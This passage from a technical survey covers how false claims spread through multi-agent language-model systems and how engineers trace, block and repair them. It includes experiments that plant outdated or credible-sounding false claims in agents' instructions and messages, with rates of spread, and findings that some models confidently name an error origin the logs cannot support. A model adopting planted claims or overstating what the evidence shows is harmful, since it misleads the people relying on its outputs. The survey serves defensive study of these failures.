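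A language model asked to pick the facts that materially supported each conclusion nearly always included a certificate. In the longest chains, the arrows it chose reached only half the descendants but 95% to 100% of those that needed repair. Random graphs with the same number of arrows reached about two thirds. The model did much better than agents usually do when citing their own sources, but its task was easier because it was given the rule behind each conclusion. Following only the chosen arrows also saves no work when every input is essential. On public questions that required a chain of lookups, nearly every descendant needed repair, and the calculations in the stock example are closer to that case.

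### How fast a false claim spreads

The number of outputs to withdraw depends on how far the claim travelled before anyone noticed. *From Spark to Fire* models this in rounds. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the false claim in round $t$. The communication graph is a matrix $A$, in which $a_{ij}=1$ if agent $j$'s output enters agent $i$'s input and $a_{ij}=0$ otherwise, so it records exposure rather than use. The *transmission rate* $\beta$ is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The *correction rate* $\delta$ is the probability that an agent holding it drops it. Then

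$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j \big(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that adopt it from at least one source. The bracket is a noisy-OR, which again assumes the sources act independently.

While few agents hold the claim, the formula is approximately

$$s(t+1) \approx \big[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\big]\,s(t),$$

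where $I$ is the identity matrix. Over repeated rounds, the claim's reach is multiplied by about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ each time, where $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the communication graph. Early growth therefore requires

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

If four agents all read one another, $\rho(A)=3$. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\delta=0.5$, the claim spreads, because $\beta\rho(A)=0.9$ is greater than $\delta$. If one agent holds the claim at first, it still holds it a round later with probability 0.5, and each of the other three has adopted it with probability 0.3. The expected number of agents holding the claim therefore rises from 1 to $0.5 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.4$. Growth slows as fewer agents have yet to adopt it, and under the full formula the expected number levels off at about 38%, or 1.5 of the four agents. If the agents instead formed a ring, each reading only one other, $\rho(A)$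 would be 1 and the claim would die out, because $0.3 < 0.5$.

The condition concerns whether a claim can keep growing among agents that read one another repeatedly. A one-way chain has $\rho(A)=0$, so it can never meet the condition, but it can still deliver an error to its last agent. In a chain of five agents with $\beta=0.92$, the value fitted in the study, a claim survives all four links about 72% of the time in a single pass. By the end of the study's chain experiment, planted text had reached 92% of the agents. The unrolled graph of the stock run has no loops, so it also has $\rho(A)=0$, yet the path gains in the earlier calculation made the error grow by 39%.

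The evidence for the model is also weaker than its close fit suggests. In the main calibration, the researchers planted meaningless codewords and counted an agent as infected only if its output contained the exact codeword. The fitted rates therefore measure verbatim copying and exclude paraphrases. Each fit adjusted two parameters to match only four points on a curve. On logs with actual false claims, the mean squared error was 0.029, or a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

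In one team of four fully connected agents, $\beta\rho(A)-\delta$ fell from 0.68 to 0.15 when the researchers added a defence. The value was still above zero, so the condition still predicted growth, but only 8% to 17% of agents held the claim at the end, compared with 76% without the defence. The researchers describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

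### Planting false claims in real frameworks

The researchers also planted an outdated notice in the instructions of one agent in each of six frameworks. In five of them, every agent had adopted it by the end, and in the sixth, an average of 89% of agents had. In teams with a central coordinator, a false claim planted at the coordinator reached everyone, while one planted at an ordinary worker reached only 10% or 16% of agents, depending on the framework. These experiments probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because models are trained to follow their instructions.

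In a separate test, the false claim arrived as a message. When the claim was stated plainly, it rarely reached the final result, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did in 47% of runs. When the researchers worded it to sound credible, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth.

The average number of polluted rounds rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. This measure counts the erroneous material produced before the correction, so it would rise even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

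### Detection without blocking

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* sits between the agents and keeps a *lineage graph*, a record of each claim's source and the claims that support or contradict it. It splits every message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the defence blocks the message and returns it with the evidence so the sender can rewrite it. Depending on the setting, it either checks uncertain claims against outside sources or passes them on with a warning. An auditor can also build the lineage graph from old logs to find where a claim entered.

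The researchers removed parts of the defence to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Runs with an uninfected result |
|---|---|
| No defence | 2.2% |
| Checks claims but doesn't block or return messages | 3.1% |
| No checking of claims | 14.4% |
| Checks whole messages instead of claims | 40.0% |
| Complete defence, main tests | 89% to 94%, depending on the setting |

Detection alone had almost no effect, although it used nearly five times as many tokens as no defence. The complete defence was less reliable in some conditions than its averages suggest. In one framework, the setting that used the fewest tokens kept only 58% of results clean against one type of attack.

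"Rollback" in this study means returning a message before anyone else reads it. The results are good evidence for blocking a suspicious claim early, but they don't show how well a system can withdraw a claim that other agents have already used.

### Repairing what agents have already used

Correcting the source is not enough once agents have stored conclusions drawn from it. In Chae and colleagues' simulation, questions affected by an outdated conclusion were answered correctly 90.7% of the time when only the source was corrected, and 99.6% when the conclusion was also removed.

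Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared ways to repair 150 failed runs after the false memories had been identified. Their method follows recorded dependencies forward, ignoring steps that merely came later, and reruns only the affected steps that the final answer needs. They then asked the same question again with the repaired memory, to see whether the failure returned. The third column below combines the two results:

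| Repair | Answer corrected | Corrected and still right when asked again | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the run retrieved | 34% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 41% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Follow dependencies, rerun selected steps | 85% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Follow dependencies, rerun almost every step | 84% | 78% | 24.0 |

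Selective reruns corrected the most answers with modest computation, but more of the failures recurred than after the broader rerun. The broader rerun may therefore be worth the extra computation for a company that will reuse the memory.

The test provides less evidence about cleaning up derived memories. The method kept 141 of the 143 it considered because each still had some trusted support. Its rule keeps a claim if even one unaffected source supports part of it. Suppose the first analyst took the stock figure from the false memory and the sales figure of 400 a week from a database. The rule would keep the forecast of 31 weeks because the sales figure is sound. A certificate would catch the mistake, since the sales figure alone doesn't determine the forecast.

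Withdrawing a false message also requires finding every copy of it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studied 220 cases in which agents had accepted a repeated false claim about a colleague's availability. When asked again with the full conversation, the agents gave the false answer 58% of the time. Removing the single most necessary message reduced this only to 50%, but removing the whole group of supporting messages reduced it to 2%. Copies can also exist outside the conversation. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes false claims that pass through agents' private memories and through articles that other agents later find by search.

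Telling agents that a claim has been withdrawn can create a new error. In an example from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), some models noted that a statement no longer had support and then answered that it was false, when the correct answer was "unknown". If the company withdraws the stock figure before it has the right one, an agent might similarly conclude that stock is low. It is safer to send the corrected figure with the withdrawal, or to state that the figure is unknown.

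### What a recall cannot undo

Repairing the agents' records doesn't reverse their actions outside the system. When a stored belief turns out to be false, *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revokes the beliefs derived from it and quarantines summaries until they can be rebuilt. It marks reversible actions for compensation and records irreversible ones as leaked. For example, if an agent has already paid a refund because of a false belief, the system can flag the payment but can't get the money back.

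An action classed as reversible may not actually get reversed. Li and colleagues' system only logs that an action needs compensating, so something else has to carry out the compensation. Each tool is also classed as reversible or irreversible in advance, although a refund may be reversible only until the payment settles. The system reduces the need for recalls by blocking irreversible actions while relevant beliefs are still provisional, but it can't repair descendants whose origin nobody recorded.

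Emails and reports sent to other organisations are similar. The company can send a correction, but it can't make the recipients read it, and it can't trace what they did with the original. If it records the recipients of each outgoing message, it at least knows where to send the correction.

The writer's advice in the stock example led to no action, so there is nothing to reverse, but the company has still lost time. If it discovers the misreading a week later and orders at once, the parts arrive four weeks after the original decision. The stock lasts only 3.1 weeks, so the company is out of stock for most of a week even if it corrects every record.

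## How often tracing finds the right origin and path

A company has to find the right step before it can correct an error or recall the outputs that rest on it. Researchers mostly measure this with Who&When, the benchmark that the usual definition of a decisive error comes from. The best methods identify the step marked as decisive in about half of the benchmark's easier runs and a third of its harder ones. But that step isn't always the error's origin, and Who&When scores don't measure whether a method found the path the error took.

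### The benchmark and its scores

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. The 58 "hand-crafted" runs come from Magentic-One, a fixed team in which one agent directs the others. The other 126 are "algorithm-generated" and come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task. The tasks require agents to search the web, read files and combine what they find. Experts studied each run and agreed, over several rounds, on the responsible agent and the decisive step.

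A method receives the log and selects one agent and one step. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which it selects the marked agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it selects the marked step. A near miss counts as wrong. Some experiments also give the method the correct answer to the task, which an engineer investigating a real failure often doesn't have. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are from experiments that don't provide this answer.

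The hand-crafted runs are harder because they are longer, with up to 130 steps. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that always blaming the first step would be right in 16% of the generated runs but only 2% of the hand-crafted ones.

The simplest methods prompt a model without building a graph. The model may read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it finds the error, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contains the error (*binary search*). In the original tests, Zhang and colleagues found that reading step by step was better for locating the step where the error occurred, because models struggle to pick out details from a long text.

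### The October 2026 comparison

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues compared their method, EMFA, with ten others. These are the main results, in percent:

| Method | Hand-crafted, agent | Hand-crafted, step | Generated, agent | Generated, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.00 | 4.20 | 29.10 | 19.10 |
| Prompt with the whole log | 48.28 | 5.17 | 59.52 | 15.87 |
| Prompt step by step | 34.30 | 6.90 | 28.30 | 17.80 |
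| GraphTracer | 69.74 | 27.97 | 67.42 | 44.35 |
| FALAT | 73.00 | 29.10 | 59.70 | 38.00 |
| CHIEF | 72.41 | 29.31 | **68.80** | 45.60 |
| EMFA | **74.14** | **32.76** | 66.67 | **50.00** |

EMFA scored 32.76% on the hand-crafted runs (19 of 58), slightly ahead of CHIEF's 29.31% (17 of 58). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for EMFA's score is about 21% to 45%.

The rows also come from different models. EMFA used GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues obtained CHIEF's scores with DeepSeek-V3.2. The choice of model can matter more than the choice of method. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B or GLM-4.7, all newer than GPT-4o, its step accuracy fell to 25–29% on the hand-crafted runs and about 40% on the generated ones. They may have tuned EMFA's instructions to GPT-4o. CHIEF's step accuracy on the generated runs varied even more, from 33% to 52% across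 six models that also had the correct answer.

Plain prompting can do better than the table suggests. All its step scores there are below random guessing on the generated runs. But when Zhang and colleagues tested their trained tracer, AgenTracer, they also gave the whole log to Claude Sonnet 4, which named the right step in 38.83% of the generated runs and 18.97% of the hand-crafted ones. So the gap between 15.87% and 50.00% is partly due to the difference in models.

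Better evidence for EMFA's graph comes from removing parts of the method while keeping the model the same:

| Version of EMFA | Hand-crafted, step | Generated, step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.76 | 50.00 |
| No search for loops | 31.03 | 33.33 |
| No tracing of errors along the graph | 1.72 | 13.49 |
| A model picks the suspects directly | 18.97 | 29.35 |

Having a model choose the candidate steps directly lowers the score by 14 points on the hand-crafted runs and 21 on the generated ones. The 1.72% result is less informative, because that version only considers steps in loops, and many failures don't involve a loop.

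The large effect of the loop search on the generated runs is harder to interpret. The complete version found the marked step in 63 runs, the version without loops in 42, and the version with only loops in 17. The last two add up to only 59, so better suspects can't explain the whole gain. Some of it must come from how the model chooses among them or from chance.

### The same model with and without a graph

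Two newer studies compare graph methods with plain prompting on the same model. *DeFA* reports results for eight methods with each of three models. Jin and colleagues reran CHIEF and plain prompting with DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly on TraceElephant, the benchmark with replayable runs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected its 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a software repair agent. The table shows step accuracy in percent and uses the best of the plain prompting methods in each comparison:

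| Runs | Model | Plain prompting | Graph method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all | GLM-5.2 | 31.5 | 52.7 (DeFA) |
| Who&When, all | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.8 | 48.9 (DeFA) |
| Who&When, all | Qwen3.8-Max | 37.5 | 50.0 (DeFA) |
| Who&When, generated | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.8 | 39.8 (CHIEF) |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.3 | 24.1 (CHIEF) |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.9 | 23.5 (CHIEF) |
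| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1 | 25.2 (CHIEF) |

Graph methods usually keep an advantage when the methods compared use the same model, but its size varies a lot. CHIEF's 3-point lead on the hand-crafted runs is smaller than the variation between its own repeated attempts. On CaptainAgent's runs, CHIEF gains 10 points in Who&When and nothing in TraceElephant. The TraceElephant runs are about twice as long, and the two benchmarks also assign blame differently, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

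Graph methods also use more computation than a single prompt, which may explain some of their advantage. DeFA makes an average of 8.7 model calls per run. But removing both of its graphs, while still splitting long logs into segments, lowered its step accuracy with GLM-5.2 from 52.7% to 36.4%. Removing only the arrows that show how errors spread, just before the final decision, lowered it to 40.2%, even though the suspects were the same.

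This is good evidence that the explanations attached to the arrows help, but weaker evidence that the arrows are correct. Each arrow in DeFA comes with a written explanation of how one step affected another, and the test removed both. A fairer test would keep the explanations and scramble the arrows, much as Zhao did when predicting which runs would fail.

CHIEF's graph had mixed effects on its own. Wang and colleagues gave a model the graph and the correct answer but left out the later stages of the method. Compared with prompting on the whole log, step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs rose from 5.17% to 18.96%, but agent accuracy fell from 50.00% to 37.93%. The complete method reached 29.31% step accuracy and 77.59% agent accuracy. CHIEF also retrieves worked solutions to similar tasks, so not all of its advantage comes from following dependencies.

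The advantage is smaller than in the table if a guess counts as correct within three steps of the marked one. With GLM-5.2, DeFA then scores 71.7% and prompting with the whole log scores 68.5%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompting scores higher, at 72.8% to DeFA's 69.0%. An engineer who reads the neighbouring steps anyway may gain little from the graph, although a margin of three steps covers much of a short run.

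Newer models without a graph still have lower exact accuracy than methods that use one. Reading step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna found the marked step in 32% of the generated runs and 19% of the hand-crafted ones, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show whether the advantage of using a graph will last.

Methods that don't use a graph can also do better than plain prompting. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to recognise decisive errors from a language model's internal states as it processes the log. The network identified the right step in 45.4% of the generated runs and 33.3% of the hand-crafted ones, both higher than in their rerun of CHIEF. It scores each step but doesn't show the path the error took.

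Another method, FAMAS, repeats the failed task many times and looks for steps associated with failure. When given the correct answer, it had a step score of 41.38% on the hand-crafted runs, the highest in Wang and colleagues' comparison. But it used about 432,000 tokens per run, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

### Long runs and planted errors

Accuracy falls steeply on long runs, which all these averages obscure. DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the marked step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Errors far from the end of a run are also harder to find. When Chen and colleagues let an agent without a dependency graph browse complete logs from Magentic-One, it found 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of a run and only 8% of those in the first third. Tracing is most needed for early errors, because their symptoms appear much later.

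Scores are much higher when researchers plant the errors. On 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer collection made this way, DeFA named the right step in 76% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 68% to 72% for prompting with the whole log. REPA's 77% for locating faulty agents also came from planted faults. Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, and many of the Pro runs are short.

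The same method can score differently even on one benchmark. Jin and colleagues also tested whole-log prompting on text runs from Who&When Pro, and got only 21% to 33%. They used different models, prompts and runs. The ranking of the plain methods also varies. On TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better with the whole log than step by step, while Jin and colleagues found the opposite with all three of their models. Scores from separate papers are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

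### One marked step and two rules for choosing it

Even a method that always found the origin wouldn't get full marks on Who&When. It would score roughly 45% on the 88 runs in the earlier comparison, because the origin and the marked step coincided in only 40 of them. That is close to the scores of the best methods. A higher score on Who&When therefore doesn't necessarily mean a method is better at finding where errors begin.

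TraceElephant uses a different rule. If a later agent has the job of checking for a mistake and could still have corrected it, the blame falls on the point where that agent misses its chance. In the original stock example, the critic only compared the two analyses. Suppose instead that the company had told it to check the stock figure against the warehouse report, and it didn't:

| The critic's job | Origin | Blamed in Who&When | Blamed in TraceElephant |
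|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two analyses | Retriever, step 1 | Retriever, step 1 | Retriever, step 1 |
| Check the figure against the warehouse report | Retriever, step 1 | Retriever, step 1 | Critic, step 4 |

In the second row, correcting the retriever would still have saved the run, so step 1 is the decisive error. But under TraceElephant's rule, the run was recoverable after step 1, because a careful critic would have caught the mistake. A method that names the retriever is scored as right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, even though it has found the origin.

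TraceElephant's formal definition is stricter than its rule about checkers. It places the failure at the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, this would often be the last step, because until then the writer could still open the warehouse report or give the right advice by luck. Annotators therefore have to judge which corrections the team could reasonably expect, which depends on the agents' instructions.

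People don't always agree on such judgements. Three annotators labelled the TraceElephant runs, and their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. These values are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues divided the runs among the annotators and don't state how many runs more than one person labelled independently. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, but their consensus doesn't show that another group would choose the same steps.

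Another problem with Who&When is that its logs omit the agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer couldn't reliably assign blame from the log alone. Who&When Pro handles some of this ambiguity by accepting several answers for certain runs.

Researchers can also avoid the labels by testing whether diagnoses improve agents' performance. DeFA's diagnoses replaced the analysis of failed runs in Trace2Skill, a system that turns past runs into written advice for an agent. Accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original system. The diagnoses were therefore useful, but a diagnosis can contain good advice even if it is wrong about which step caused the failure.

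### GraphTracer's path scores

Only *GraphTracer* among these papers claims to score paths. Zhang and colleagues report "source" accuracy for finding the root cause and "path" accuracy for tracing the failure's complete route. They give no formula for path accuracy, and their results columns are headed "Source (Agent)" and "Path (Step)". The two measures look like the usual agent and step scores under new names.

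The numbers support this reading. AgenTracer's paper reports ordinary agent and step accuracy in the same three areas, also with the correct answer available:

| Area | AgenTracer, agent | AgenTracer, step | GraphTracer, "source" | GraphTracer, "path" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.95 | 18.85 | 76.42 | 19.73 |
| Mathematics | 59.32 | 57.63 | 62.18 | 60.84 |
| General agent tasks | 53.28 | 36.17 | 56.47 | 38.72 |

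The last column, "path", probably measures whether the method named the right step, not whether it reconstructed the whole path. If it measured whole paths, GraphTracer would have reconstructed them in about 98% of the mathematical cases where it found the source, but in only 26% of the coding cases. AgenTracer doesn't report paths, yet its step scores show almost the same pattern.

GraphTracer's training does compare whole paths. It rewards a proposed path according to the number $d$ of steps one must add or delete to turn it into the labelled path:

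$$r_{\text{path}} = e^{-d/\sigma}.$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 1. Suppose the label for the stock example is 1→2→4→5. A tracer that returns 1→3→4→5 has found another real route from the true origin, but its path differs from the label by one deletion and one addition, so it gets $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. A tracer that returns 2→4→5 has missed the origin but is only one edit from the label, so it gets $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The path reward alone is therefore higher for the worse answer, though a separate reward for the source can offset this. A fair score would have to count every route that carried the error as correct.

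### GraphTracer's headline figures

The main claims in *GraphTracer*, from October 2025, are identical to those Zhang and colleagues made for AgenTracer a month earlier. Checking them against the results in each paper gives:

| Claimed gain | Support in AgenTracer's paper | Support in GraphTracer's paper |
|---|---|---|
| 18.18% over Gemini-2.5-Pro on Who&When | The largest difference in its table is 17.38 points | The table has no row for Gemini-2.5-Pro |
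| 12.21% over DeepSeek-R1 on Who&When | One difference in its table is 12.20 points | The table has no row for DeepSeek-R1 |
| 4.8% to 14.2% for teams that use the diagnoses | An experiment with three rounds of feedback | No experiment |

In AgenTracer's experiment, a team that failed a task received the tracer's reasoning before trying again. The gain was 4.8% for the OWL system on general tasks and 14.21% for the MaAS system on mathematical problems. The abstract Zhang and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, repeats this range and the 18.18% figure.

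GraphTracer's table on Who&When also has a row that probably repeats earlier results under another name. With the correct answer available, it lists scores of 51.7%, 9.7%, 61.1% and 29.5% for Gemini's DeepResearch, which searches the web. AgenTracer's paper lists 51.72%, 9.72%, 61.11% and 29.52% for Gemini-2.5-Pro without web search. Two different systems are very unlikely to match on all four scores. Without the correct answer, however, the agent scores in the two tables differ by 18 to 19 points.

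No one outside the AgenTracer and GraphTracer teams has confirmed the two methods' scores in these comparisons. Chen and colleagues found no runnable code for either method, tried to rebuild both and couldn't match the published results. The 4.8% to 14.2% is therefore modest evidence for AgenTracer and none for GraphTracer, and the 18.18% should not count as evidence for either. GraphTracer's scores in the October 2026 comparison also come from its own paper, so they are only weak evidence for using graphs. The tests of DeFA and the rerun of CHIEF are better evidence.

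### Labels for edges, carriers and amplifiers

A proper test of path tracing would need runs in which people had marked the use edges, the carriers and the amplifiers. None of the benchmarks in these comparisons has these labels. Who&When and TraceElephant mark one agent and one step, and Who&When Pro adds only the type of error.

GraphTracer's own collection comes closest, with 2,147 failures automatically labeled with the root cause and one path. Planting an error establishes only where it starts, so Zhang and colleagues label the path by following the arrows forward and choosing, at each step, the output that contributes most directly to the failure. The arrows depend on agents' citations, which are unreliable, and a single path can't represent an error that spreads along several routes.

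People checked the arrows in Sang and colleagues' 100 runs, but each run involves only one agent, and the labels don't distinguish carriers from amplifiers. On the existing benchmarks, a method would get full marks for the original stock example by naming the retriever at step 1, even if it missed both analysts and the critic.

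## What cannot be traced when logs are incomplete

When a tracing method identifies the wrong step, the method may have failed or the log may not contain the answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three possible reasons for such failures: the record may be incomplete, the record may be complete but the decisive step hard to recognise, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. The paper recommends better record-keeping even for steps that are hard to recognise, but even with full records, the best method that Chen and colleagues tested missed about two thirds of the marked steps.

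### What the agents' inputs add

To collect the runs for TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues placed a program between the agents and their language model. The program recorded every request and response without changing the agents. Of the 380 runs, 220 failed. For each step, the log gives the agent's name, its complete input, its output and any tool calls. The metadata for each run include the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code. Each run comes with a working copy of the system so researchers can replay the run.

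In one experiment, an agent searched a log for the faulty step while parts of the log were hidden from it. The agent also had the correct answer to the task.

| What the method could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Prompting a model with the whole log gave a similar pattern, with step accuracy falling from 28% to 16%. Hiding the inputs and metadata mostly makes it harder to identify the step, because the outputs alone often suggest which agent went wrong.

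The outputs can't show, for example, whether the writer ignored a warning or never received it. Some of the loss probably also comes from TraceElephant's rule for blaming checking agents, which a method can't apply without information about what each agent was supposed to do.

Because the logs in Who&When omit the inputs, a developer can't reliably attribute the errors in at least 39 of the 184 runs (21%). Even a perfect method could therefore reliably find the marked step in only about 79% of the runs. The best methods score far lower, so missing inputs explain only part of their errors.

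With a complete log, replay improved accuracy only slightly. The browsing agent proposed up to three suspect steps, and the system reran each one with an input that steered it away from the supposed mistake. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. Replay couldn't help if the marked step wasn't among the suspects. Each replay also stopped after three more steps, so these figures don't show what full reruns could achieve.

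### Fields that reveal a failure and fields that locate it

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested individual log fields on 312 generated traces, 216 of them with a planted fault. In each trace, a chain of components has to update one record, such as a customer's order. In the faulty traces, one component chooses a valid reference to the wrong record. No error is visible until a later step looks up the reference. The update then succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check finds the mismatch.

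Five language models received these traces with different fields visible. With everything visible, they detected faults almost perfectly and named the originating step in 33.8% to 97.2% of faulty traces, depending on the model. With only metadata, such as event types, statuses, tool names and dependency edges, they still scored 99.5% or better on a detection measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. But they named the originating step at most 0.5% of the time. In 97.9% of cases, they instead named the step where the damage appeared.

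Views limited to generic OpenTelemetry fields, or to those of OpenInference, a related standard, gave nearly the same results. These views left out the content of the components' decisions, which an engineer could probably capture by turning on message recording.

Zhu and Pu then sorted the fields into seven groups and removed them selectively, using 144 of the faulty traces:

| Fields available | Right step, lowest to highest of five models |
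|---|---|
| All seven groups | 40.3–100% |
| All except decision content (the reference each component chose) | 0% |
| All except provenance (what each reference points to, and retrieved documents) | 9.0–66.0% |
| All except relations (parent and dependency edges, and links from memory to its source) | 56.2–100% |
| All except tool inputs, results and changes of state | 81.2–100% |
| All except the values compared in the final check | 39.6–99.3% |
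| All except success or error status | 41.0–100% |
| Only identity, decisions, provenance and the final check | 86.1–100% |
| Only decisions, provenance and the final check | 5.6–61.8% |
| Only tools and state, the final check and status | 0% |

The models scored zero without decision content partly because of how the test was designed. The faulty traces come in pairs that differ only in where the wrong choice was made. Without decision content, the two traces in a pair are identical, so a method that gives both the same answer can score at most 50%. The models could have reached that limit, but 98.1% of their answers named the later step that looked up the wrong reference.

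Removing the dependency edges did not consistently lower accuracy. Qwen 3.7 Max found the right step in 40.3% of cases with all fields, in at least 56.2% without the edges, and in at least 86.1% with only identity, decisions, provenance and the final check. When the view contained only the trace's structure, its edges and the status of each event, no model found the origin of any error.

This is evidence against relying on a graph without content, but it doesn't show that graphs are useless. A model could solve these cases by comparing each chosen reference with the register, without following any edges. In the stock example, though, "12,400 units" becomes "31 weeks", so an investigator needs the link between the two outputs. Zhu and Pu also scored only the error's origin, and edges matter more for reconstructing its path. On the natural failures in Who&When, *DeFA* located errors less accurately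 without its graphs.

The main test covers only one family of faults, in which a wrong reference takes effect later. Zhu and Pu repeated the test on 144 new faults from the same generator and got similar results. They also tested a second kind of fault, in which a component accepts conflicting evidence, but used only 25 faulty traces and one model. The model located 92% of the origins when it had all fields, and none without decision content.

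Accuracy is much lower on natural failures than on generated traces. On 218 TraceElephant runs, the five models found the marked step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when they could see the content and in none when it was hidden, so content matters for natural failures too. Zhu and Pu shortened long inputs in these runs, which may have removed useful evidence.

### Records that fit several histories

Suppose the log of the stock run keeps the agents' names, the six arrows and the final advice, but omits the warehouse report and the text of all other messages. The retriever may have misread the report at step 1, or the writer may have given bad advice at step 5 even though every figure was correct. The log is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine where the error originated.

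Zhu and Pu tested whether models give that answer. They took 72 pairs of traces with different origins and hid fields until everything the model saw was identical within each pair. The instructions told the models to report insufficient evidence if the trace didn't identify one origin. A second version of the instructions also told them to rule out alternative origins before answering. The table shows how often each model still named one origin when many other fields remained visible, and how often it wrongly declined to answer on traces that did identify the origin:

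| Model | Named one origin without enough evidence | Same, told to rule out alternatives | Wrongly declined | Same, told to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When Zhu and Pu hid most of the fields, no model named an origin. Some models therefore seem to name an origin when a log looks detailed, even if it lacks the information needed to distinguish between the possible origins. A detailed log without the crucial field can be more misleading than a sparse one. An engineer can guard against this by having a program check that the necessary fields are present before asking a model where the error began.

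Missing fields can also make it impossible to tell whose request an agent was carrying out. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, consider an agent that acts for several people at once. They prove that if the log doesn't record whose authority each action was taken under, nobody can generally work it out from the order of events and their causal links. Their worked example fails because the two assignments of six actions it compares are the same. The result still holds, since moving one of the actions from one person's request to the other's leaves every logged field unchanged. The remedy is to attach a request identifier to each action as it happens.

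An agent's reasons can also be unclear from its logs. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two investigations of a database fault in which an agent checks the same component, once as part of a general checklist and once in response to an error message. The paper argues that saved states don't hold enough information to reliably tell such cases apart afterwards, and recommends recording the agent's reason at the time. But the recorded reason may be a justification produced after the decision, as in Batra and colleagues' debates.

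### Naming several suspects

Even a complete log may support several reasonable diagnoses. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore asks for a set of steps, each with a reason. For the stock run, the set could include the step where the retriever misread the report and the step where the critic treated two analyses of one figure as independent.

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, add a statistical guarantee. Their method scores stretches of a run by how likely they are to contain the decisive error. It cuts steps from the beginning until the rest scores no higher than a threshold, does the same from the end, and returns the steps that survive both cuts. The threshold comes from $n$ runs with known decisive steps. If new failures resemble those runs, the returned stretch contains the decisive step with probability

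$$1-\alpha \le P < 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

For a 90% guarantee, $\alpha = 0.1$ and at least nine labelled runs are needed.

The guarantee holds on average over many failures, not for each one, and any mistakes in the labels carry over. It also doesn't ensure a useful answer, because a method with poor scores may have to return most of the run. The steps returned must form an unbroken stretch, so that an engineer can restart the system just before it. If the only suspected steps in the stock run are 1 and 5, the method has to return all five, whereas a list could name just those two.

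### Finding a source from the network alone

Suppose the company finds the false stock figure in many agents' memories but has no record of their messages. It knows only which agents can message each other and which ones hold the figure. Shah and Zaman (2009) study the same problem for rumours in *Rumors in a Network*. In their model, one person starts a rumour, and everyone who hears it passes it to each neighbour after a random delay. An investigator knows the network and who has heard the rumour, but not when they heard it or from whom.

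Their method counts the orders in which the rumour could have spread from each person. For a network without loops, the number of orders that start with person $v$ is

$$R(v) = \frac{N!}{\prod_u T_u^v},$$

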